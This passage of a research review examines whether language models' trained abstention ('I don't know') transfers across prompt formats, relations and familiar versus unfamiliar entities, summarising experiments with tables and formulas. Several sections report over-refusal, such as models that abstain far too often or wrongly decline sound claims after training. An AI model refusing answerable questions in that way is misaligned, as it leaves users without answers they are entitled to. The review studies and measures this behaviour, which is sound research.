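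Although the extra "Unknown" option made these models abstain far too often, their abstentions weren't arbitrary. They chose "Unknown" on 85.1% of the logic problems for which it was the right label, compared with 34.5% of those with a definite answer. Their accuracy on the problems they did answer was about 91%, up from 79% when they had to answer everything.

This experiment used finished models, so it can't show what any one round of abstention training taught them, but it does give a hint about where the habit comes from. Among the smaller Gemma 4 models, versions with instruction tuning (fine-tuning to follow users' requests) abstained more than versions without it. The difference nearly disappeared at 26 and 31 billion parameters, so the habit may be less of a problem for today's largest models.

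*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* found that confidence also has a large influence on which questions a model declines. Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence on four-option trivia questions before they offered abstention as a fifth option. Its effect on abstention was about ten times larger than the effects of the alternatives they tested, including features of the question's topic and wording. If models only reacted to the extra option, confidence measured without it shouldn't have predicted abstention so well.

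The prompt still affected how often the models abstained. It falsely warned that some questions might have no correct answer, and it advised the model to be cautious. Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of the questions under this prompt, too few for the analysis. Kumaran and colleagues also altered confidence inside Gemma 3 27B, and found that the model abstained less when they raised it and more when they lowered it. But they built the adjustment by comparing the model's confidence in its best answer with its confidence in the abstain option, so some change in abstention was to be expected.

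These results suggest a way to combine the two views. The format of the prompt may largely determine whether the model considers abstaining and how unsure it must be to do so, while its estimate of its own knowledge influences which questions it declines. If so, a sharp drop in the abstention rate under a new format would be little evidence about whether that estimate transfers.

### Abstention that nobody invited

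Yin (2026), in *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, reports training that produced abstention without an invitation, which would mean that abstention doesn't always depend on one. The task was to judge whether evidence supports a causal claim. A typical flaw was survivorship, where an analysis looks only at the cases that lasted. The main test prompts told the model to act on the analysis instead of asking for an opinion on it, and the right response was to decline and explain what was wrong.

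Yin trained Qwen2.5-14B on 1,063 prompts, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. Yin trained a control model the same way, but shuffled the fine-tuning responses so that each claim was paired with a response written for a different claim. The comparison also included a version of the model trained for general reasoning.

| Model | Correctly declines flawed claims when told to act | Correctly declines them when asked to evaluate | Wrongly declines sound claims |
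|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25% | 75–85% | 8.9% |
| General reasoning training | 10% | 60–75% | 28.5% |
| Trained on correct pairs | 100% | 100% | 1.1% |
| Trained on scrambled pairs | 5% | 7.5% | 91.1% |

The first row is good evidence that cues strongly affect the model's behavior. Before training, the model could usually find the flaw when asked to look for one, but it mostly went along with the analysis when told to act on it. Training on the correct pairs closed that gap without making the model reject everything. The model trained on scrambled pairs of the same claims and responses rejected nearly all sound claims. Selective refusal therefore required training on responses that matched their claims, not just exposure to refusals. Kang and colleagues' control with randomly assigned abstentions supports the same conclusion.

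It is much less clear that anything transferred to a new kind of question. The training and test prompts came from the same families of tasks, so the defect types in the test weren't new. Some of these families are defined by the command to act on the analysis, so the model had probably been trained on that format too. Yin has no record of a check for overlap between individual training and test items. Only five of the 281 sound claims were explicitly held out, and the trained model accepted all five.

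The sample is also small, because the 40 responses behind each percentage for flawed claims are repeated generations from only eight templates. Yin treats the 40 responses as independent, which puts the lower end of the trained model's 95% confidence interval at 91.2%. Counting each template once, as eight successes out of eight, would put it at about 68%. That would still be above the untrained model's interval, which would reach about 59% if that model had succeeded on two of the eight templates.

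All the models in the experiment came from one family, and the raters were AI models whose versions weren't recorded. The two rating sessions agreed on every response to the prompts that told the model to act, but no human expert checked them. Supervised fine-tuning alone also reached 100%, so the experiment can't show whether reinforcement learning added anything. The trained model almost never checked a calculation before rejecting a claim. It may have learned to recognise what each flaw typically looks like, which would be a subtler cue than an instruction.

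One of Yin's side experiments resembles the test in which Wang and colleagues removed the instruction. Yin trained a model on prompts that spelled out the criterion for judging a claim, then tested it on prompts that didn't. The model still declined 95 to 97.5% of the flawed claims, whereas the rate for Wang and colleagues' model had fallen to zero. However, Yin's test prompts seem to have asked for an evaluation, and the untrained model already did well on prompts of that kind. A difference in training may also matter. Wang and colleagues' training mixture included the instruction in some prompts but not others, so a model could learn to treat the two differently. If all of Yin's training prompts included the criterion, its presence couldn't help the model decide when to decline.

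### Training the instruction into the model

A stronger test of transfer appeared in November 2026. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) trained Qwen3 models to behave without an abstention instruction as they would with one. They used a single maths problem about the price of a 36-minute payphone call. The problem gives the rate after the sixteenth minute but not the rate before it.

In each of ten training steps, the model wrote 32 responses to this problem without an instruction. A frozen copy of the original model then read the same responses, but with an instruction to answer if the information allowed it and otherwise to abstain. Training moved the first model's predictions towards those of the second by minimising

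L = E [ (1/T) Σₜ D( p(· | x, y_<t) ‖ p₀(· | c, x, y_<t) ) ].

Here x is the problem, c is the instruction, y_<t is the response up to token t, and T is the full response's length. The trained model's next-token probabilities are p, and the frozen copy's are p₀. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the first set of probabilities is from the second, and E is the average over the model's own responses. This gives the model a signal of how it would respond if told that it could abstain, which the uninstructed half of Wang and colleagues' prompts may have lacked.

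Li and Gu tested the trained models with no instruction in the prompt. On Qwen3-4B, abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 47.0% to 86.1%, while wrongful abstention on answerable ones rose from zero to 3.2%, so the refusal gap grew from 47 to about 83 points. The original model abstained on only 74.8% of unanswerable questions when given the instruction at test time. The questions covered topics far from payphones, including history and graduate-level science. On the science questions, the abstention rate nearly tripled to 72.5%. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained much less and did worse than it would have with the instruction.

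To find out which feature of the example mattered, they put back the missing sentence about the first sixteen minutes and changed nothing else. Training on this solvable version produced no gain, with abstention at 45.8%. Five short scenarios with missing information but no mathematical content raised it to 76.7% on average, so neither the wording of the payphone problem nor its subject can account for the transfer. But an ordinary solvable arithmetic problem also raised abstention, to 60.9%, so some of the instruction's effect can evidently pass into the model without a missing premise.

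This is the best evidence here against the strong claim that abstention stays tied to its training format. However, it covers only one model family and questions whose wording reveals the defect. A question about a birthplace the model never learned has no such defect in its wording. The method also needs a model that already responds to an instruction to abstain. Li and Gu expect that handling false beliefs will require a stronger teacher or outside information when the instructed model shows no doubt about them.

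## Whether transfer depends on the relation being asked about

Language models abstain more on some kinds of fact than on others, even when the prompt wording and answer format stay the same. A model with no information about a particular star or company might guess the star's constellation but decline to name the company's head. If abstention training doesn't remove this difference, abstention learned from birthplace questions could carry over to some new relations but not others.

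### Fifteen relations, all with invented subjects

The best evidence of this unevenness comes from SyntHal, Lu and colleagues' benchmark of invented subjects. Seven of its 15 relations are about people: father, mother, occupation, university, sport, playing position and musical instrument. The others are about companies (chief executive, headquarters), landmarks (country, continent), superheroes (archnemesis, secret identity), products (developer) and stars (constellation). Each relation has one fixed question in which only the subject's name varies.

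Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each reply as either a hallucination (any specific answer) or a refusal, and its labels matched those of human annotators on all 200 replies they checked. The appendices give each model's refusal rate only as an average over the 15 relations. In the main experiment, Lu and colleagues used the system prompt to instruct the model to answer with a single short phrase. They also tried two variants.

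| Model | Told to answer in a short phrase | No system prompt | Told to say "I don't know" if it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 36.5% | 62.2% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.5% | 99.9% | 99.97% |
| Mistral 7B | 52.0% | 73.3% | 96.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.9% | 72.8% | 100% |

Asking for a short phrase encouraged guessing, especially in Qwen. When the prompt explicitly invited them to abstain, all four models declined nearly every question, whatever the relation. SyntHal has no answerable questions, so it can't measure a refusal gap or show whether the models had become good at recognising ignorance.

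### How to measure the linearity of a relation

Lu and colleagues think the unevenness comes from how a model represents each relation. The model represents each token as a vector, a list of thousands of numbers that changes from layer to layer. Some relations are linear, meaning that one affine map (multiply by a matrix, then add a fixed vector) turns the vector of almost any subject into roughly the vector of the matching object.

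*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2023) studied such maps in GPT-J, an early open model. For most relations, the maps predicted the model's answers well. An exception was the relation between companies and their chief executives. GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method tried in the paper matched its answers more than 6% of the time. The model evidently stored these facts and retrieved them through a more complicated computation.

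The linearity score in the SyntHal study comes from real facts, such as actual landmarks and their countries. It takes three steps:

1. Run the model on a question followed by its correct answer. Average the vectors of the subject's tokens in a middle layer to get s, and the vectors of the answer's tokens in a late layer to get o.
2. Use three-quarters of the pairs to fit the map ô = Ws + b by ridge regression. In its usual form, this means choosing W and b to minimise Σᵢ ‖Wsᵢ + b − oᵢ‖² + λ‖W‖², here with λ = 1. There are fewer pairs than dimensions, so without the penalty on large weights many different maps would fit the training pairs exactly.
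3. On the remaining quarter, compare the prediction with the true object, using the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

The score is the average improvement over the subject's own vector:

Δcos = mean of [cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o)].

If a subject's vector has a cosine of 0.05 with its object and the prediction has a cosine of 0.97 with that object, the pair contributes 0.92 to the score. In Lu and colleagues' examples, the score is 0.62 for a company's chief executive, 0.92 for a star's constellation and 0.94 for a landmark's country.

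A cosine can't exceed 1, so a score of 0.94 implies that the landmarks' own vectors had an average cosine of at most 0.06 with their countries. With a starting point that low, a map could score well by predicting vectors close to those of country names in general, without finding the right country. This may also explain why chief executives score as high as 0.62, even though Hernandez and colleagues could recover hardly any of them. A prediction that merely resembles a person's name is much closer to the answer than the company's vector was.

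The score reflects more than answer type. Lu and colleagues also checked how often such a map leads to the same first token as the full model, on facts the model got right. The two matched 53 to 56% of the time on average across 28 relations, compared with 20% for always giving the most common answer. Relations with a higher Δcos tended to match more often, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.90.

### Models guess more on linear relations

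In every model tested, the more linear relations had higher hallucination rates. The table gives the correlation between linearity and hallucination rate across the 15 relations, and the average refusal rate. A correlation of 1 would mean that hallucination rates rise in a perfectly straight line with linearity.

| Model | Correlation between linearity and hallucination rate | Average refusal rate |
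|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.658 | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.583 | 79.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base version | 0.809 | 33.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.836 | 52.0% |
| Mistral Small 3 (24B) | 0.897 | 35.9% |
| Mistral Large (123B) | 0.584 | 32.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.599 | 12.9% |

Judging by the squared correlations, linearity accounts for about a third of the differences between relations in Llama and 80% in Mistral Small. Larger models don't clearly do better. Mistral Large, with 123 billion parameters, refused less often than the 7-billion-parameter Mistral. These models are all well behind those in use today, and the newest may behave differently.

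Fifteen relations are also too few to estimate a correlation precisely. For Gemma, the 95% interval runs from 0.19 to 0.95, and leaving out the question about superheroes' archnemeses raises the correlation from 0.66 to 0.80. For Qwen, leaving out chief executives lowers it from 0.60 to 0.52. But the correlation stays positive in all four main models whichever relation is left out, so no single relation accounts for the pattern. An earlier version of the study used six relations and a simpler score, and its correlations were 0.78 to 0.82. The wider spread with 15 relations suggests that the strength of the effect depends a good deal on which relations and models one picks.

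The base version of Llama is the most informative result for abstention training because it has been through pretraining but not post-training, the later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a model into a chat assistant. The base model already guessed more on linear relations, and this pattern was stronger than in the chat version. Post-training raised the refusal rate from 33.5% to 79.5% but did not remove the pattern. So the unevenness probably comes from pretraining, and developers who train a model to abstain start from a different baseline for each relation.

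This comparison uses only one pair of models, and two details could distort it. The labelling rules count off-topic replies as refusals, and a base model may produce more of those. The chat version also refused so often that there was less variation for linearity to explain, which could have lowered its correlation. Frequent refusal can't explain the equally low correlation for Mistral Large, which refused only 32.1% of the questions.

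### Why linearity might encourage guessing

Under the proposed mechanism, the model can use the same map for every subject of a linear relation, and the map gives an output even for a subject absent from the training data. An invented star still has a vector, so the map still produces a constellation, and no step fails in a way that could indicate that the fact is missing. For a less linear relation, the model has to store each fact separately. A lookup for the chief executive of Dalete Systems returns nothing, and this failure can lead to a refusal.

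The mechanism makes a refusal more likely but doesn't guarantee one, since at least one model invented a head for Dalete Systems. It also fits two results from questions about real subjects. First, when the models gave a specific answer, they were right more often on the more linear relations (with a simpler version of the score, the correlations were 0.48 to 0.57). Second, 80.9% of their 13,960 wrong answers were plausible, meaning the right kind of answer, such as "fashion designer" for someone's occupation. An implausible one gave a magazine executive's job title as an athlete's playing position. The share of plausible errors rose with linearity in all four models, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.82.

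The structure that may lead a model to invent a constellation for a fictional star probably also helps it identify the constellations of real stars it has rarely read about. A developer who trains the model to ignore such guesses would therefore lose some correct answers. The loss should be smaller for relations where answers are hard to guess, because the model's guesses are rarely right.

### The number of possible answers

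Another explanation is that linear relations tend to have few possible answers. There are seven continents and 88 constellations, but a great many people could be running a company. A model may be more likely to guess when there are few options, regardless of the geometry of its vectors. Having few options could also raise the linearity score, because the answers' vectors may lie close together.

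Lu and colleagues tested this with several measures of how varied the real answers are. One is the effective number of answers,

N = exp(−Σₖ qₖ ln qₖ),

where qₖ is the share of subjects whose correct answer is k. Four equally common answers give N = 4, and if one answer is almost always right, N is close to 1. They then predicted hallucination rates from the model, a measure of this kind and the linearity score, using 60 data points (four models times 15 relations).

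Linearity remained a significant predictor with five of the six sets of controls. The exception was the logarithm of N (p = 0.088), where adding linearity raised the adjusted share of variation explained only from 61.4% to 64.6%. The estimated effect hardly changed between controls, with a 0.1 increase in the linearity score associated with a hallucination rate 14 to 15 points higher.

The significance tests are probably too favourable because they treat the four points for each relation as independent, and the 60 points come from only 15 relations. With so few relations, it's hard to separate the effect of linearity from that of the number of possible answers, and both may matter.

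Other explanations were weaker. Controlling for the length of the prompt or the name made little difference to the correlation, which was still 0.68 to 0.69. Gemini also rated how real, fictional or nonsensical each name looked and how well it suited its type. Controlling for any one of these ratings still left a correlation of 0.67 to 0.70.

All of this evidence is correlational, since nobody has made a relation more or less linear inside a model and then checked whether its guessing changed. The prompt also limits how much linearity matters. Without a system prompt, the correlation held up in Gemma, Mistral and Qwen (0.66 to 0.80), while Llama guessed too rarely to show one. When invited to abstain, Gemma and Qwen refused every question, so their guessing did not differ between relations. A model seems to guess when its inclination to do so passes a threshold, with the relation influencing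 the inclination and the prompt influencing the threshold.

### Linear structure also helps training spread

Linearity may be useful as well as risky. Mehri and Schütze (2026) found in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* that fine-tuning generalizes best when it builds on knowledge that is easy to read out linearly. Schütze also co-wrote the SyntHal study, so both findings come from the same research group.

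The researchers took relations that models already knew and replaced the answers with random words. For the relation between a place and its continent, Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They then fine-tuned a model on some of the places, for example teaching it that the emblem of Italy in a fictional novel shows a crab, without ever showing it the rule. Finally, they tested whether the model would also answer "crab" for Munich, a city not in the training data, when the prompt was worded differently.

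To measure how readable a relation was in the untuned model, they trained a linear classifier to predict the original answer from that model's vector for the subject. They first compressed each vector to 16 numbers, and they tested the classifier only on subjects it hadn't seen. The score is the classifier's accuracy, with every answer counting equally, minus the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. Unlike Δcos, it gives no credit for a wrong answer of the right type.

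Across 70 relations, this score predicted how well the new labels spread to held-out subjects, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 in each of eleven models. The models ranged from 2 to 27 billion parameters and included the recent Qwen3.8-27B. All had learned their training examples perfectly, so incomplete training doesn't explain the differences in how well the labels spread.

How well a model knows the facts explains only part of this result. The untuned model's accuracy in recalling the original answers had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.74 with the spread of the new labels, which fell to 0.40 to 0.58 after controlling for linear readability. Readability still had a correlation of 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling together for recall, the number of answers, the number of training subjects and how often the subjects appear in a large collection of pretraining text. So a model can know a set of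 facts and still be unable to use them to generalize the new labels.

The errors suggest that the linear structure that helps a model apply a new label to the right subjects also leads it to apply the label to some wrong ones. If a fine-tuned model answered "zebra" for Munich, for example, Mehri and Schütze translated this back to "Asia" and checked whether the classifier also ranked Asia highly for Munich. The wrong answer was among the classifier's top three for 21.5% of the 37,571 errors, compared with 8.8% when the errors were shuffled between subjects. It was among the untuned model's own top three for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling. These comparisons leave most of the errors unexplained.

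### What this could mean for abstention

Mehri and Schütze didn't train or test abstention, so applying their result to abstention is an inference. Their labels depended on the original answer, so every European place got the crab. "I don't know" should instead depend on whether the model has the information, which need not be related to what the answer is. Abstention could transfer in the same way only if the subject's vector contains something that separates known cases from unknown ones. A signal of whether the subject is familiar might do this.

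Without such a signal, linear structure could lead the model to abstain based on the wrong property. Suppose most of the unfamiliar villages in a training set are in one country. If a village's country is easy to read from its vector, the model could learn to decline questions about villages in that country, including villages it knows. Tests on new villages from the same dataset might not catch this, because they would probably have the same imbalance.

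Moving to a new relation raises another problem, which a toy model makes clearer. Suppose a model abstains when

u + t > g,

where u is its internal evidence that it doesn't know the answer, g is the strength of its best guess, and t is a push towards abstaining that it gets from training. If linear relations produce stronger guesses, a small t might be enough for questions about chief executives but too small for questions about constellations. Training on constellations would need a larger t, which might then make the model decline to name chief executives it actually knows.

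On this account, a model trained on less linear relations would still guess too often on linear ones, and a model trained on linear relations would refuse too often on less linear ones. This could happen even if the model's signal of ignorance were equally good in both cases. The prediction assumes that t is the same for every relation. If training instead changes the default answer separately for each relation, as the evidence on Kang and colleagues' "blind guess" suggested it might, there could be little transfer in either direction.

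### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have trained abstention on some relations and then measured the refusal gap on each held-out relation separately. The closest is the ParaRel test by Zhang and colleagues, but it pools the results for all held-out relations, so it can't show whether abstention transferred more easily to some relations than to others, or whether linearity made a difference.

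Gekhman and colleagues have better evidence about the opposite habit. They trained PaLM 2-S on true answers to questions it didn't know, and found that this lowered its accuracy on relations absent from the training data as well as on the trained ones. They modelled test accuracy as

accuracy = β₀ + β_K (N_K/N) + β_U (N_U/N),

where N is the number of training examples, and N_K and N_U are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned to answer correctly.

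| Test questions | β₀ | β_K (known examples) | β_U (unknown examples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained relations | 36.9 | 7.3 | −8.3 |
| Held-out relations | 36.2 | 3.2 | −3.0 |

If the model learned enough unknown facts to fill half of the training set, its predicted accuracy would drop by about 4 points on trained relations and 1.5 points on held-out ones, a little over a third as much. Gekhman and colleagues think the model learned to produce answers that its knowledge doesn't support. If so, a habit of guessing can spread from "Where is [E] located?" to "Who founded [E]?", and a habit of abstaining might too. But the model could also have become worse at recalling facts in general, and accuracy alone can't distinguish the two explanations. Gekhman and colleagues tested their abstention-trained model only on the trained relations.

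Other tests of transfer change the dataset instead of the relation. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024), models trained to abstain on TriviaQA did better on Natural Questions than models that were only prompted to abstain. Both datasets are general trivia collections that cover many kinds of fact, so most relations in the test had probably come up in training. A model could also score well just by refusing, because the measure counts correct answers and justified abstentions equally. Since 75.35% of the Natural Questions items were unknown to the model, refusing every question would have scored 75.35% there, and 100% on ALCUNA, a third dataset in which every question was unknown.

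*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) also changes the dataset, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a new relation either. Its results are still useful for comparing training methods. On two unfamiliar datasets, "I don't know" replies had a precision of 91.0% and 87.5% with its method, against 81.6% and 74.7% with R-Tuning.

The materials for a direct test already exist. Researchers could train a model to abstain on half of the SyntHal relations, mixing in real questions it can answer, and then test it on the other half. They would need to measure the refusal gap for each held-out relation before and after training, with both invented and real subjects. They could then swap the halves and repeat the test. If transfer depended on linearity, the gaps should vary with Δcos even among relations with similar numbers of possible answers.

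Anyone running such a test would also have to decide how different two relations must be to count as separate. Lu and colleagues found that the relation between a product and its developer seems to contain at least two parts. Fitting separate maps for car companies and software companies raised the linearity score by 0.018 and 0.009. These gains are small, but they suggest that the categories in a dataset don't always match the way a model organises its knowledge. A model might represent a held-out relation in almost the same way as a trained one, and new subjects under a trained relation could be further from the training data than they look.

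## Whether transfer depends on how familiar the entity is

Even when every question asks for the same kind of fact, such as a person's birthplace, a model may abstain on one person and guess on another, and much of the difference seems to come from whether the name is familiar. A model that never saw a person's name in training can't have learned where that person was born, so an unfamiliar name is a good reason to abstain. A familiar name is a much weaker reason to answer, because the model may have learned about the person without learning that fact. Abstention training could therefore transfer easily between unfamiliar subjects but do little to reduce errors on familiar ones.

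### A signal for names the model recognises

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a signal in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a model's internal vector x as a combination of a few directions from a large fixed set:

x ≈ b + Σⱼ aⱼ dⱼ.

Here dⱼ is a direction, aⱼ is how active that direction is on this input, and b is a constant. Most of the aⱼ are zero for any input.

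They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, songs and cities. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. For every direction j and entity type t, they then calculated

s(j, t) = (share of unknown entities on which j is active) − (share of known entities on which j is active),

and picked the direction whose lowest score across the four types was highest. This rules out a direction that works only for players, say. The winning direction is active on the invented player Wilson Brown and on the invented film "20 Angry Men". A search in the opposite direction found one that is active on LeBron James and "12 Angry Men".

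These directions came from the base model, but they also affected refusals in the chat model. When Ferrando and colleagues added a multiple of the "unknown" direction to the vector for the name, the 2-billion-parameter chat model refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, whatever the entity's type. Adding the "known" direction made it invent a birth date for Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

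The added vectors were about twice as large as the model's own, so adding them shows only that the "unknown" direction can cause refusals. Altering the weights so that the model could no longer write to that direction was a better test of what normally happens, and it greatly reduced refusals. This fits the general-skill view, in which fine-tuning links refusal to a signal the base model already has.

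Companies such as Dalete Systems were not among the four types. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) included companies and products in its tests of Pythia, a family of base models. A linear classifier could tell real subjects from invented ones using the vector for the subject's name, with an AUROC above 0.9 in most tests on models with more than 2 billion parameters. The paper scored each relation separately, so this doesn't show that one signal covers both people and companies. The Pythia models still gave specific answers about invented subjects, as one might expect from models without abstention training.

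Anthropic's chat model Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to decline to answer by default. Features that favour an "I can't answer" reply are active on any prompt in chat format, and features for familiar names suppress them. The name Michael Jordan triggers this suppression, but the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin doesn't, so the model declines to say which sport Batkin plays.

### When the name is familiar and the fact is not

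A mechanism that responds to a familiar name can let the model answer when it recognises the name but lacks the fact. Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to name a paper by a little-known researcher, but when asked for one by the famous researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a well-known image recognition paper that he didn't write. The features for familiar names were weakly active in the Karpathy case, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline.

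Larger models seem to make proportionally more errors of this kind. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked 25 models for short overviews of Wikidata entities, along with three facts about each, such as a person's occupation, birthplace and children. An automated check first set aside abstentions and tested whether the reply described the right entity. If it did, a second check scored the three facts.

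Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters failed the entity check in 54.8% of attempted replies, compared with 11.9% for the larger proprietary models. The error rate on individual facts differed less, at about 52% for the smaller models and about 27% for the larger ones. The larger models usually identified the right entity but still got many details wrong.

Abstention rates varied enormously, even within one company's models:

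| Model | Abstains | Fails the entity check | Errors on individual facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.4% | 21.6% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49.7% | 7.7% | 28.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.3% | 10.8% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5 | 10.1% | 8.2% | 23.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36.9% | 10.3% | 28.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0% | 14.2% | 27.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 37.9% | 10.9% | 27.5% |

Newer models have replaced all of these. GPT-5 mini abstained on half of the questions and GPT-4.1 mini on almost none. GPT-5 mini's rate of entity errors was nearly two-thirds lower than GPT-4.1 mini's, but its rate of fact errors was only a quarter lower. Claude Opus 4.1 abstained on more than a third of the questions and had nearly the same error rates as GPT-4.1, which almost always answered. The models also differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of abstention, but it fits the idea that models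 abstain mostly on questions about entities they don't recognise.

The scoring overstates factual errors because it counts omitted facts as errors. A model that described an actor correctly but abstained on how many children he had would lose the point for that fact. The benchmark therefore gives no credit for abstaining on one fact while answering the rest, although this behaviour would best address errors about familiar entities.

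Models may also have a signal for whether their answer is right. In a Gemma chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found a direction that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones, with an AUROC of 0.73 across films, cities and songs. But the wrong answers could have involved familiar or unfamiliar names, so the score doesn't show whether the signal works for familiar names.

### Separating two kinds of error

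In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues separated errors by how much the answer depended on the subject. One error that does depend on it is "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago". The model has learned to associate Obama with Chicago, and the same association would correctly answer a question about where he worked. If the model says that an unknown Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, that answer doesn't come from anything it has learned about her.

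They tested the base versions of LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral 7B on 12,293 incomplete sentences, such as "The name of the father of [subject] is". For each error, they blocked the attention connections that carry information from the subject's name to the point where the model produces its answer. They then measured how much the model's predictions changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence

JSD(p, q) = ½ D(p ‖ m) + ½ D(q ‖ m), with m = (p + q)/2,

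where p and q are the probabilities for the next token before and after the block, and D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the subject made no difference, the result is zero.

An error counted as associated if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, since some correct answers also fall below it. The unassociated group probably includes errors that depended moderately on the subject.

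### What refusal tuning achieved

Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA on 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors, replacing the model's answers with refusals drawn from ten templates. They added 1,000 questions that the model had answered correctly, with those answers unchanged. Then they tested the model on 200 new questions of each kind. It refused 82% of those that had produced unassociated errors, as mentioned earlier, 28% of those that had produced associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly.

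The refusal gap is therefore 82 − 29.5 = 52.5 points for unassociated errors and 28 − 29.5 = −1.5 points for associated errors. The second gap is indistinguishable from zero in samples of this size (the 95% margin is about 9 points), so the tuned model was no more likely to refuse when it had a false belief about a familiar person than when it had a true one. The 28% refusal rate on associated errors reflects only a general increase in refusals, not partial transfer.

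Pooling the errors would have hidden this. Combined in the proportions LLaMA made them, the two kinds give a refusal gap of about 44 points. If the test rates held for all 12,293 questions, accuracy on answered questions would rise from 28.5% to about 51%. But associated errors would rise from 16% to 43% of all errors, because the training would have removed most of the others.

Training on associated errors also worked badly. In a second experiment, all 1,000 refusals replaced associated errors, and the tuned model refused only 33% of new questions of that kind. That is 5 percentage points more than after training on unassociated errors, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model trained on associated errors refused 23.5% of the questions that had led to unassociated errors. So adding examples about familiar people doesn't obviously solve the problem, at least with this training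 method.

Ordinary refusal tuning would resemble the first experiment more than the second. If a developer collected LLaMA's errors on these questions at random, 84% would be unassociated. The model could fit most of those examples by learning to refuse when it doesn't recognise the name.

### Popular subjects and confident errors

Familiarity, measured by monthly Wikipedia page views, explains much of the pattern. For subjects in the lowest of the three popularity groups, 94% of LLaMA's answers were unassociated errors and only 1% were associated errors.

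In the highest group, 52% of answers were correct, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. So associated errors are most common on the subjects people are most likely to ask about.

Cheang and colleagues also tested how well various signals separate each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROC for LLaMA.

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
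|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the final token's vector | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Classifier on attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Classifier on the subject's vector | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |

Page views alone detect unassociated errors well, so a rule of refusing whenever the subject is obscure could account for much of what the tuned model learned. Such a rule would also withhold some correct answers, because models do know some facts about obscure subjects. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns that gating answers on familiarity leads to more abstention on little-known entities. Some of the correct answers that LLaMA withheld after tuning may have been about such entities.

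For associated errors, popularity and answer probability are no better than chance at telling wrong answers from right ones. Consistency across five sampled answers per question is only a little better, with an AUROC of 0.62. Training methods that choose abstention examples by the model's own confidence will therefore tend to miss these errors. Yet in the tests on six models in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, training with correctness labels did not do detectably better at the same coverage. These labels identify confident errors in the training set, but they may not give the model a way to recognise new ones.

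### Does overlap inside the model explain the failure?

Cheang and colleagues think refusal tuning fails on associated errors because the model produces them in much the same way as correct answers. Refusal tuning can generalise only if the errors share some feature that correct answers lack. Unassociated errors have such a feature, because little information about the subject reaches the final token and the vectors there stay close together. Their average cosine similarity at layer 25 is about 0.5, compared with about 0.2 for both associated errors and correct answers.

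The silhouette coefficient, which is near 1 for well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones, shows the same pattern. Measured against correct answers, it was 0.40 for unassociated errors and 0.002 for associated errors. Some of this difference follows from how they sorted the errors, since the final token gets its information about the subject through the connections they had blocked. But the subjects' own vectors, which don't depend on those connections, also differ in this way. Compared with the vectors for correct answers, they are about 5% shorter for unassociated errors in the middle layers and about the same length for associated errors.

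The overlap is a plausible reason for the failure, but it isn't complete. A classifier with an AUROC of 0.69 has found something that distinguishes associated errors from correct answers. At a cutoff of 0.5, its sensitivity was 0.601 and its specificity 0.679. Used as a rule for refusing, it would have a refusal gap of

0.601 + 0.679 − 1 = 0.28,

or 28 points. The same calculation gives 79 points for unassociated errors, well above the 52.5 points that tuning achieved. So the tuned model left usable information unused even where training worked. The fine-tuning was light, with a single pass over 2,000 examples and small add-on matrices in place of a full update of the weights. A heavier recipe might do better on both kinds of error, though 28 points would still be a modest gap.

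The results may also depend on the starting model. These were base models completing sentences, so the tuning had to teach them to refuse almost from scratch. A chat model that already declines by default might respond differently to the same examples. The detailed refusal results are for LLaMA, and Cheang and colleagues describe Mistral's as similar.

The experiment doesn't test transfer to new relations, because it used only four (father, mother, spouse and date of birth) and held none of them out. All four have people as subjects, and each uses a single sentence template. The Obama example, about a city of birth, is only an illustration. If the two kinds of error are spread unevenly across the four relations, the model could also have learned partly from the relation. Separate results for each relation would show whether this happened.

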